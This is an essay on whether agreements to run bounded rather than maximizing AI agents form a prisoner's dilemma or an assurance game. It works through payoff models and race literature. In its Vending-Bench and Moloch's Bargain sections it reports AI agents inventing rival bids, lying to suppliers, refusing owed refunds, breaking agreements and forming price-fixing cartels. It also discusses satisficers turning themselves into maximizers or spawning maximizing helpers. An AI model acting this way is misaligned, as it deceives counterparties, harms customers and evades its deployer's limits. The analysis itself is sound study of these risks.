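# Agreements to Use Limited-Ambition AI Agents: Prisoner's Dilemma or Assurance Game?

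## Bounded agents, maximizing agents and the games deployers may face

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. It can look things up, write to people, place orders and run code. A company or public body that runs an agent for its own purposes is a deployer, whether or not it built the underlying model. The deployer decides what the agent should achieve and how hard it may push to achieve it. An agent that pursues one objective as far as possible can find methods that nobody at the deployer foresaw or would have approved, and these can harm the deployer, its competitors or uninvolved people.

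Deployers could agree to forgo agents of that sort and run only agents that stop once they have done a task well enough. Whether the agreement would hold depends on what a party gains by breaking it. If each party does better by breaking it whatever the others do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If each does best by keeping it as long as the others do, they are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. A trade body that wanted the agreement to last would need some means of enforcing it in the first case, but in the second would mainly need to give the parties reason to trust one another to keep it.

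### What makes an agent bounded

Suppose a company needs 500 office chairs. It can tell its purchasing agent to buy 500 chairs of a given standard, at no more than 80 euros each, by the end of the month. An agent with this goal is a bounded agent, because it can meet the goal in full. Once it has ordered the chairs at 78 euros each, it has nothing left to do. If the company instead tells the agent to cut the cost of furniture as far as possible, the agent is a maximizing agent. After finding chairs at 78 euros, it will look for them at 77, and it will never reach a point at which it has done enough. It may go on to cancel standing contracts, pay late, or buy chairs that fall apart within a year, all of which count as success by the company's chosen measure.

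A bounded agent must have a ceiling on its goal, and after meeting that goal it must stop, or at least stay within set limits of effort, scope and resources. Without the second condition, a machine tasked with making ten paperclips may go on counting them forever to remove any doubt that there are ten.

Researchers have proposed several designs that fit this description to varying degrees. The oldest is the satisficer, which has an ordinary objective where more is better, but stops searching when it reaches a set level.

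Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the ways human buyers fill an order, ranks them by expected payoff and picks at random from the top tenth or hundredth. Picking from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as frequent as in the original distribution. A ruinous action that human buyers take once in ten thousand orders therefore occurs at most once in a thousand, and the expected harm from running the agent is at most ten times that of the ordinary behaviour (a hundred times, for the top hundredth). A quantilizer has no goal that it can fully meet, but its designer limits how hard it searches. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, which is a drawback for a purchasing agent that fills orders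 all year.

Aspiration-based agents do not try to increase any quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that is given a set of acceptable results and plans its steps so that the expected totals fall inside that set. In one example, the goal is to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges and apples in any mix, for at most one euro apiece. Many plans meet such a goal, so the agent can choose a cautious one. The guarantee covers expected totals and assumes an accurate model of the environment, so a single order may still exceed the price cap. SatisfIA, a research project on such agents led by co-author Jobst Heitzig, distinguishes this approach from satisficing. A satisficer still tries to raise some measure up to a point, and so remains exposed to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become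 unreliable once someone makes it a target.

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer without any outside push. A satisficer is content once the expected value of some quantity reaches a threshold. A maximizer of that quantity in the same position would produce at least as much of it, in expectation. A satisficer that can rewrite its own code therefore has a simple way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximizer. This is the natural choice if rewriting its code is easy and working out directly how to reach the threshold is hard.

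One of the post's readers described a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. A satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips enters a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and it gets ten if it declines. A satisficer would accept the nine because that meets its target, so before the toss it can expect only 8.5, which is below the target. A maximizer would decline and could expect nine. Other readers objected that this result depends on how a satisficer is defined. They argued that if the objective itself has a ceiling, so that nine paperclips and ten count the same, the agent has no reason to rewrite itself. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer of a bounded quantity, and that the remaining disagreement was about words.

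An agreement between companies would be difficult to word, though. According to another comment on the post, which is closer to commercial practice, a satisficer will often find it simplest to build a maximizing helper, which may carry on after the satisficer has stopped. A purchasing agent may be unable to rewrite itself, but it may well be able to start other agents. With a cap of 80 euros, it could hand the haggling to a second agent instructed only to get the lowest possible price, and the company would still have complied with the wording of the agreement. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer might avoid this, since handing over to a maximizer is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. This protection works only while such delegation is very unusual in the distribution of ordinary actions, which it would not be where agents start other agents every day. A usable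 agreement would have to state whether it governs the deployer's instructions, the agent's conduct, or everything the agent sets in motion. The games below simplify this by treating keeping and breaking the agreement as two distinct options.

### Five games

Two deployers that have agreed to use bounded agents can each keep the agreement or break it by running a maximizing agent. A deployer gets R (reward) if both keep the agreement, P (punishment) if both break it, T (temptation) if it alone breaks it, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it alone keeps it. The order of these four payoffs determines which game the deployers are in.

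| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply if the other keeps | Best reply if the other breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Break | Break |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | R > T, P > S and R > P | Keep | Break |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Break | Keep |
| Harmony | R > T, S > P and R > P | Keep | Keep |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Break | Break |

In the prisoner's dilemma, breaking the agreement is the dominant choice, meaning that it is better for a deployer whichever move the other side makes. Both deployers therefore break it and end with P, although both could have had R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) adds that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason its way to this outcome.

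The assurance game works differently. Its standard illustration comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755, in which a party of hunters can take a deer only if everyone stays at his post. When a hare runs past one of them, he goes after it without scruple and, in the passage that the John Templeton Foundation's *All the World's a Stag* quotes, cares very little that his companions have lost their prey. In *The Stag Hunt* (2001), the philosopher Brian Skyrms gives a hunter a payoff of 3 for hunting hare, whatever the other does, 4 for hunting stag in company and 0 for hunting stag alone. A hunter who is sure of his companion has no reason to leave, but one who thinks the companion is as likely to leave as to stay does better on average by hunting hare. Skyrms traces the name "assurance game" to a 1967 article by the economist Amartya Sen. Both outcomes, all stag and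 all hare, are stable once reached, and how sure of each other the players must be to hunt stag depends on the exact payoffs.

In chicken, each deployer would most like to be the only one that breaks the agreement, but mutual breach is the worst result for both, so a deployer that finds the other already in breach still keeps to its own limits. In harmony, each deployer does better by keeping to its limits, whatever the other does, so they need no agreement. In deadlock, breaking is the dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both deployers also prefer mutual breach to mutual restraint, so they have nothing to gain from an agreement.

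Small changes in payoffs can turn one of these games into another. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, illustrates this with two men in a rowboat. They sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and there is a hot dinner across the lake. Each prefers to row whether or not the other does, so the game is harmony, which Skyrms calls "Prisoner's Delight". If they instead sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone sends the boat in circles, and the game becomes a stag hunt. In a third version, each man has a pair of oars again, but there is no dinner and both are very tired. They would still like to get home, but each would rather rest whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In Skyrms's payoff tables, each step changes only one or two numbers.

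### An illustrative model

The same can be done for deployers by changing only how much a maximizing agent harms the company that runs it. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate which comparisons determine which game deployers face.

Let b be what each deployer earns when both keep to bounded agents. A deployer that is alone in running a maximizing agent gains an edge over its rival worth g, and a deployer that is alone in keeping to bounded agents loses l. When both run maximizing agents neither has an edge, so g and l drop out. Two kinds of harm pull the other way. Own harm, h, is the expected loss that a maximizing agent causes to its own deployer, such as a cancelled contract that the company needed or a fine for what the agent did to a supplier. Shared harm, s, is the expected loss that one maximizing agent causes to every deployer in the agreement, for example because suppliers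 close their ordering systems to all agents. The four payoffs are then:

- R = b
- T = b + g − h − s
- S = b − l − s
- P = b − h − 2s

P includes 2s because both maximizing agents are operating and each causes shared harm s. If one agent is enough to cause the whole shared disaster, a second adds no harm, and P includes s rather than 2s. The payoffs count harm to outsiders only to the extent that courts, regulators or angry customers turn it into a cost for the deployer, which is included in h.

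If its rival keeps the agreement, a deployer does better by breaking it when T exceeds R. The b cancels, so this reduces to g > h + s. If the rival runs a maximizing agent, the deployer does better by breaking the agreement when P exceeds S, which reduces to l > h + s. In both cases, the deployer weighs only the shared harm that its own agent does to the deployer. It ignores the equal harm to its rival, and it suffers the harm from the rival's agent whether or not it breaks the agreement.

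Now set b = 10, g = 4, l = 5 and s = 1, and let own harm rise.

| Own harm h | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 4 | Assurance game |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 4 | Harmony |

With h = 1, a maximizing agent does its deployer little harm, and each deployer breaks the agreement whatever the other does. With h = 3.5, a deployer that breaks the agreement alone ends up slightly worse off than if it had kept it (9.5 against 10), but a deployer that expects the other to break it still prefers to break it too (4.5 against 4). With h = 5, a maximizing agent does its deployer so much harm that a deployer would avoid using one even if its rival did.

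Here the deployers face an assurance game only in a narrow range, where h + s is more than g, so that a deployer does not gain by breaking first, and less than l, so that it does not gain by holding out alone either. With these numbers, the range runs from h = 3 to h = 4. In general its width is l − g, so it exists only if l is larger than g. If the two are equal, rising own harm changes the game directly from a prisoner's dilemma to harmony. If g is larger, the game in between is chicken, which arises whenever g > h + s > l. For example, swapping the two values, so that g = 5 and l = 4, and keeping h at 3.5 makes T, R, S and P equal to 10.5, 10, 5 and 4.5.

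So for an assurance game, maximizing agents must hurt the companies that run them, and a company must also lose more by falling behind (l) than it gains by getting ahead (g). The second condition is plausible in some markets and not in others. If the contest only moves a fixed amount of business from one company to the other, g and l are equal. If the company that falls behind can no longer cover its fixed costs and must leave the market, l is larger. If the lone maximizer wins most of its new business from companies outside the agreement, g is probably larger.

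The model assumes that h is the same whether one deployer breaks the agreement or both do, which makes the strip narrower than it may be in practice. A deployer that breaks the agreement alone may well attract more blame and heavier penalties than one of two that break it. Suppose own harm is 3.5 for a deployer that breaks alone and 2.5 for each when both break, with g and l both at 4. Then T (9.5) is less than R (10) and P (5.5) is greater than S (5), so the deployers have an assurance game even though l does not exceed g.

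Deadlock cannot arise in the model so long as both harms are positive, because mutual breach then always leaves the deployers worse off than mutual compliance. It becomes possible if a maximizing agent also does more useful work that the rival's agent does not cancel out. The model can represent this extra work as a negative own harm, h. At h = −3, the payoffs T, P, R and S are 16, 11, 10 and 4, so agreeing to limits would leave both deployers worse off. The case for limits would then have to rest on harm to third parties.

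Real deployers also differ from each other, and one party with prisoner's dilemma payoffs is enough to undo a two-party agreement, even if the other sincerely wants to keep it. Suppose one company has h = 1 and the other has h = 3.5. The first breaks the agreement whatever the other does, because its own harm is small. The second would keep the agreement with a reliable partner, but it can predict that the first will break it, so it breaks it too. They end with 7 and 4.5 respectively, when they could have had 10 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this case as a weaker sort of prisoner's dilemma, one that requires the players to know each other's preferences.

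### What carries over from models of races

Most published models of competition over AI describe developers racing to build more capable systems or states racing for a lead. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents language models with safety scenarios in the form of games, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. In its example of a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. An agreement to run only bounded agents does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it means both adopting a safe practice and giving up some capability, and we cannot tell from the category alone which matters more. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) instead considers the market in which companies will buy and run agents. It holds that market forces will drive the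 agents' design and deployment, but leaves open how.

One model does have deployers as its players. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies firms that decide how many of their workers to replace with AI. Each firm that automates saves on wages, but the workers it dismisses were also customers, and all firms in the sector share the lost spending equally. Suppose there are two firms, and automating one task saves a firm 6 and destroys 10 of demand, so that each firm loses 5. A firm that automates alone gains 1. If both automate, each loses 4, but a firm that holds back while its rival automates loses 5, so it automates as well. Without adjustment costs, the model is a prisoner's dilemma for any number of firms, provided that the saving is smaller than the total loss of demand and larger than the firm's own share of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no non-binding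 agreement can help.

There are two reasons to be careful in applying that conclusion to agent ambition. First, the harm in their model comes from lost wages and would be the same if every agent were perfectly bounded. Second, a firm's gain from automating in the model never depends on what other firms do, so in the example it is exactly 1 whether or not the rival automates. In the terms used above, g equals l, which rules out an assurance game from the start. The finding that firms face a prisoner's dilemma is therefore not evidence that deployers would face one when the loss from being left behind exceeds the gain from getting ahead.

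Deployers differ from racing laboratories and states in at least three respects that bear on the result. First, there are far more of them. Skyrms recalls David Hume's remark that two neighbours may easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand never could. Similarly, a stag hunt that fails if anyone leaves becomes harder with every added hunter. When a fixed loss is spread over all parties, having more of them also means that each bears less of the damage its own agent does. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find this effect in automation, where a monopolist takes the whole loss of demand into account and excess automation grows with the number of competitors.

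Deployers that buy and sell in the same markets also see each other's conduct every quarter and can respond to it, whereas a race to a decisive lead is usually pictured as ending once. In these markets, g and l are modest each time, because a company that loses an order to a rival's more aggressive agent can bid for the next one. Own harm may not shrink in proportion, since one bad action by an agent with access to a company's accounts or contracts can cost more than the total from a long run of small savings. If so, a race model that leaves out own harm, or treats it as minor compared with the prize, will overstate how much a deployer gains by breaking the agreement.

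## The case for a prisoner's dilemma: limits cost the deployer who keeps them

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement whose 1,171 signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. According to the statement, each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that no individual actor is willing to stop alone.

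The signatories build models and cannot slow research on their own, but their reasoning also applies to companies that only run agents. In the office-chair example, the buyer's bounded agent stops at 78 euros a chair. A competitor's maximizing agent keeps going until it reaches 74, perhaps by bluffing about other offers or paying the supplier ninety days late, and the competitor passes part of the saving on to its customers. The supplier bears most of the damage. The company that kept to its limits loses orders and gets nothing for its restraint, so it drops the limits the next year. Now both companies buy at 74, neither has an edge, and wary suppliers demand payment in advance from everyone. On this view, the gain from getting ahead (g) and the loss from falling behind (l) are large, the harm that returns to the deployers is small, and each side does better by breaking the agreement, whatever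 the other does.

The signatories' words do not establish that they face a prisoner's dilemma, however. A company that refuses to stop alone has P > S, which also holds in an assurance game. It faces a prisoner's dilemma only if it would also carry on after everyone else had stopped (T > R). In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026), Connor Martin writes that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. In a prisoner's dilemma that assurance would be useless, because the company that received it would do better by continuing to race. Martin also mentions a pressure that fits the label better. Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and investors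 may punish a company for slowing down even if its rival does too.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined the motives of human players. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and the experimenters varied how much risk the unsafe choice could carry for the person making it. The main finding was that falling behind drove participants to choose unsafe development. People who cut corners because they are behind seem to be avoiding S more than pursuing T, and that motive is present in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. Showing that the game is a prisoner's dilemma requires a separate reason to think that a deployer would break the agreement while its rival was keeping it.

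### Two countries and one prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives such a reason for states. It models two countries trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop at a baseline pace or to accelerate and give less attention to reducing risk.

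Exactly one country gets there first and receives A. The other receives B, which is less than A but still positive, because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for misuse, loss of control over the system or conflict between great powers. The expected payoffs are:

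- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country gains by accelerating when (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. If its rival has accelerated, it always gains by accelerating, because both countries bear c either way and holding back only lowers its own chance of coming first. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when the inequality holds. When c is larger than the left side, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. Abraham and colleagues call this case a coordination game, and its payoffs are those of an assurance game.

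With invented values of A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.2, the left side of the inequality is 0.3 × 60 = 18. A cost below 18 gives one game and a cost above it gives the other:

| Shared cost c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 70 | 60 | 42 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25 | 63 | 70 | 45 | 27 | Assurance game |

The term c includes only the losses that the two players suffer themselves. This supports the view that deployers face a prisoner's dilemma, because when a purchasing agent squeezes a supplier, most of the loss falls on parties outside the agreement. The deployers' c is therefore small, so they are strongly tempted to break the agreement.

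A small c also creates a problem for this argument, because in this model R exceeds P by exactly c. If nearly all the harm falls on outsiders, two deployers that both break the agreement are hardly worse off than two that both keep it, so they have little reason to sign it. The outsiders, who would gain most from the agreement, are not parties to it. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the deployers bear enough harm to be worse off when both break the agreement than when both keep it, but less than each gains by breaking it.

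The model also applies c only once, even if both countries accelerate. In ordinary business, it is more plausible that each maximizing agent adds to the total. If c applies once for each player that accelerates, the second row of the table changes. P drops to 20, below S at 27, and the game becomes harmony. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption that c applies only once among those that later work could change.

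They also offer a version with rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p and the countries meanwhile earn interim returns. Each earns C if both keep the baseline pace, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. If both countries stick to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

For deployers, which compete for orders month after month with no final prize, p is very close to 1. The left side is then close to zero, and the condition becomes C > F. Whether it holds depends on whether a deployer facing a restrained rival earns more in an ordinary month with a bounded agent or with a maximizing one. The RAND model can't be used to settle this, because C and F are among its inputs.

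Other work on the race also starts from the prisoner's dilemma and then qualifies it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing as a payoff matrix in which racing is the dominant strategy for both sides. They then dispute the matrix, arguing that racing raises so many risks that it is not in a country's own interest. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China and finds that the two sabotage each other in equilibrium, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the outcome worse. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment.

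The formal version of the argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), by Bova, Müller and Harack, restates its model. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system causes no disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as disaster). If the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster, because at any higher level the runner-up would prefer to lower its own safety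 enough to win.

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 83 per cent with two teams and 92 per cent with five. But this result depends on a single winner whose safety level alone determines the risk for everyone, whereas deployers run their agents side by side.

### Choosing an aggressive agent

A deployer choosing its agent's aims is much like a company owner choosing a manager's aims, a decision that economists studied in the 1980s as strategic delegation. John Vickers's *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) showed that an owner who cares only about profit can earn more by hiring a manager who aims at something else.

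Suppose an owner pays the manager a bonus that depends on profit with weight α and on sales revenue with weight 1 − α. Revenue ignores costs, so the manager acts as if each unit cost only α times its true cost, and produces more than a pure profit-seeker would. This would lower the owner's profit if the rival firm's output stayed the same. But the rival knows that the manager will produce more, so it cuts its own output to keep the price from falling too far, and the first owner earns more than with a bonus based on profit alone.

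A contest between two firms that choose quantities shows how the numbers work. Demand minus unit cost is normalised to 1, so each unit sold earns a margin of 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the firms' quantities. An ordinary agent maximizes true profit, and its best reply to a rival's quantity q₂ is (1 − q₂)/2. An aggressive agent acts as if its unit cost were 0.2 lower, so its best reply is (1.2 − q₂)/2. Solving each pair of best replies together gives:

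| Firm's agent | Rival's agent | Firm's quantity | Rival's quantity | Margin | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | R = 0.111 |
| Aggressive | Ordinary | 0.467 | 0.267 | 0.267 | T = 0.124 |
| Ordinary | Aggressive | 0.267 | 0.467 | 0.267 | S = 0.071 |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | P = 0.080 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more with an aggressive agent whichever kind its rival uses, so both firms choose one and earn 0.080 each, when they could have earned 0.111 each with limited agents. The dilemma arises without any accident, fraud or misbehaving software. Customers benefit, because total output rises from 0.667 to 0.8 and the price falls. A competition authority might therefore scrutinize an agreement between two firms to limit their agents.

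Even modest harm to the deployer ends the prisoner's dilemma. If the aggressive agent also costs its deployer more than 8 per cent of normal profit, a firm facing an aggressive rival does better to stay with an ordinary agent. Above 12 per cent, no firm wants an aggressive agent, whatever its rival uses. Between those two figures the game is chicken, because in this market a firm gains more by getting ahead than it loses by falling behind.

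A larger difficulty in applying the example to bounded agents is that the ordinary agent in the table is still a maximizer. It maximizes its owner's true profit, so it cuts its sales from 0.333 to 0.267 when its rival is aggressive. A strictly bounded agent, told to sell 0.333 and then stop, would not cut back. An aggressive agent facing it would sell 0.433, the margin would fall to 0.233, and the aggressive firm would earn 0.101, less than the 0.111 from mutual restraint. The bounded firm would earn 0.078, slightly less than the 0.080 from mutual aggression. These payoffs make an assurance game, even without any own harm.

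By the same calculation, a firm that breaks the agreement loses money until its rival's agent notices the extra output and gives way. So in a market of this kind, the dilemma arises only if restrained agents give way under pressure, and a trade body drafting the agreement could choose limits that do not make them do so.

### When firms compete on price

Fershtman and Judd also found that the result reverses when firms set prices for similar but not identical products. Although a firm cuts its output when its rival produces more, it responds to a rival's lower price by lowering its own. An aggressive agent in price competition therefore provokes a reaction that hurts its owner.

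Suppose each firm's sales equal 1 minus its own markup plus 0.8 times its rival's markup, where the markup is price minus unit cost. Two ordinary agents each choose a markup of 0.833 and earn 0.694. If one firm switches to an agent that acts as if its cost were 0.2 lower, that firm's markup falls to 0.714 and its rival's falls to 0.786. The firm that switched then earns 0.653, and the rival earns 0.617. If both firms use aggressive agents, each earns 0.578. The payoffs are ordered R > T > S > P, which makes this a harmony game, so neither firm would want an aggressive agent even without an agreement.

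A firm now gains from using a softer agent even if its rival does not. If one firm's agent acts as if its unit cost were 0.2 higher, it raises its markup to 0.952, and the rival's ordinary agent responds by raising its own to 0.881. The softer firm's profit rises from 0.694 to 0.717, and its rival's rises further, to 0.776. Customers fund both gains by paying higher prices. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners therefore reward their managers for keeping sales down.

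Whether a deployer competes on quantity or on price depends on its industry. A manufacturer that has to book capacity months ahead is closer to competing on quantity, while an online shop whose agent changes prices every hour is closer to competing on price. The argument that restraint always hurts the firm that practises it cannot apply to both.

### How much harder optimization earns

Experiments with language models give some idea of the size of the gain. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote competing versions, and twenty simulated people, each played by another language model with its own biography, commented on them and picked a favourite. One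 training method taught the model to imitate the version that most of them preferred. A second, text feedback, also taught it to predict their comments. El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained original on 1,024 new items per task, and used another model to look for harmful content.

These are the results for text feedback, where a win rate of 50 per cent would be a tie:

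| Task | Model | Win rate of trained model | Harmful content checked for | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
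| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The gains are modest and do not track the harm closely. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became less honest with almost no gain. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With text feedback alone, Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 points and its misrepresentation by 14 per cent, or about one extra misleading pitch in three hundred.

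El and Zou also checked one result with human readers, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). The readers only said which description would make them more likely to buy; they spent no money.

The win rates show that a seller gains by training its model when its rival does not, and loses if only the rival does so. If both train, one of them still wins each comparison, so the average returns to 50 per cent and R and P are equal by construction. The experiment therefore could not measure whether mutual training leaves sellers worse off, for instance because buyers stop believing any of them. El and Zou believe that the public typically bears the harm and that the companies answer for it only when a court finds them liable. If so, sellers are tempted to train their models but have little reason of their own to want an agreement.

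A test called Vending-Bench comes closer to running a business. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model spends a simulated year ordering stock, setting prices, haggling with suppliers (some of them dishonest) and dealing with refund demands. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model's instructions are to "do whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance after a year.

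Every model therefore runs as a maximizing agent, and differences in score reflect both the models' skill and their scruples. A direct test would instruct one copy of a model to stop once it reached an attainable target, such as earning $5,000, and have it compete against another copy given the usual instruction. Neither Andon Labs nor El and Zou ran that comparison, and none of their results come from deployers competing in a real market.

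The best scores of 2026 went to models that used dubious methods. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 in February, beating the previous record of $5,478, and Claude Opus 5 raised the record to $11,182 in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, over its simulated year, Opus 5 invented bids from other suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

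Opus 4.8, released between those two models, is a poor measure of how much restraint reduces earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception and power-seeking that earlier Claude models had shown, and less price-fixing, but the model also earned much less than its predecessors. Most of the failures that Andon Labs lists have nothing to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, left its machine half empty, and kept its cola priced far above competitors' after sales had stopped. It did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7, when Andon Labs had it reason less. Anthropic likewise found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, for example against instructions hidden in the material it reads.

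Honesty might actually explain one item on the list, the higher prices Opus 4.8 accepted from suppliers. Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half as much. Bluffing is a common way to get a lower price, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a later Claude model lying to a supplier about a cheaper offer from a competing distributor. The published comparison does not separate the effect of bluffing from that of bargaining skill.

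Results from the Arena, a version of the test in which several models run machines at the same location, fit the argument less well. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 there with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) bases this account on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, citing Andon Labs' results. Opus 5 set its record in the solo test, where it had no competitors. TechFeed reports that in the Arena round of 24 July it came second with about 7,000 dollars, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about 7,400. A high balance earned alone is therefore weak evidence of an edge over rivals, which is what T measures.

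Agents in the Arena also sometimes colluded instead of undercutting each other. Opus 4.8 agreed prices with its competitors, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent and threatened a price war against anyone who broke the agreement. Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in its Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations at Andon Labs. These agents found on their own the high prices that are profitable when firms compete on price. A deployer whose bounded agent kept to a fixed, moderate markup alongside such a cartel would probably gain customers, and the people buying the drinks would bear the loss.

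## The case for an assurance game: a maximizing agent endangers whoever runs it

A deployer that breaks the agreement alone gets the whole advantage of a maximizing agent, but it also exposes itself to the agent, which can reach its accounts, contracts and customer records. If such an agent is likely enough to ruin the company that runs it, the expected payoff from breaking the agreement alone (T) is lower than the payoff when both sides keep it (R), so the game cannot be a prisoner's dilemma. This argument was developed for a case with larger stakes, in which laboratories and states race to build superintelligence and the winner may lose control of a system more capable than any human institution.

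### Three kinds of race

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022), from the research group AI Impacts, gives an early version of this argument by comparing three games with invented numbers. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a side that ends up with more weapons takes everything the other side owns, worth 10. In a "suicide race", if either side builds, both lose everything they own. The "safety-or-suicide race" is in between. If either side builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everything is destroyed, and otherwise the two sides are back in the arms race.

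| Race | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Safety-or-suicide race | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Assurance game |
| Suicide race | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 | Harmony |

In the safety-or-suicide race, a lone builder is as likely to gain 10 as to lose 10, and building subtracts 1 either way. If the chance of destruction is p, building alone yields 9 − 20p. Against another builder, building yields −1 − 10p and holding back yields −10. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 45 per cent, an assurance game from 45 to 90 per cent, and a harmony game above that. Grace warns that the inputs are made up, and that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as having to do the research.

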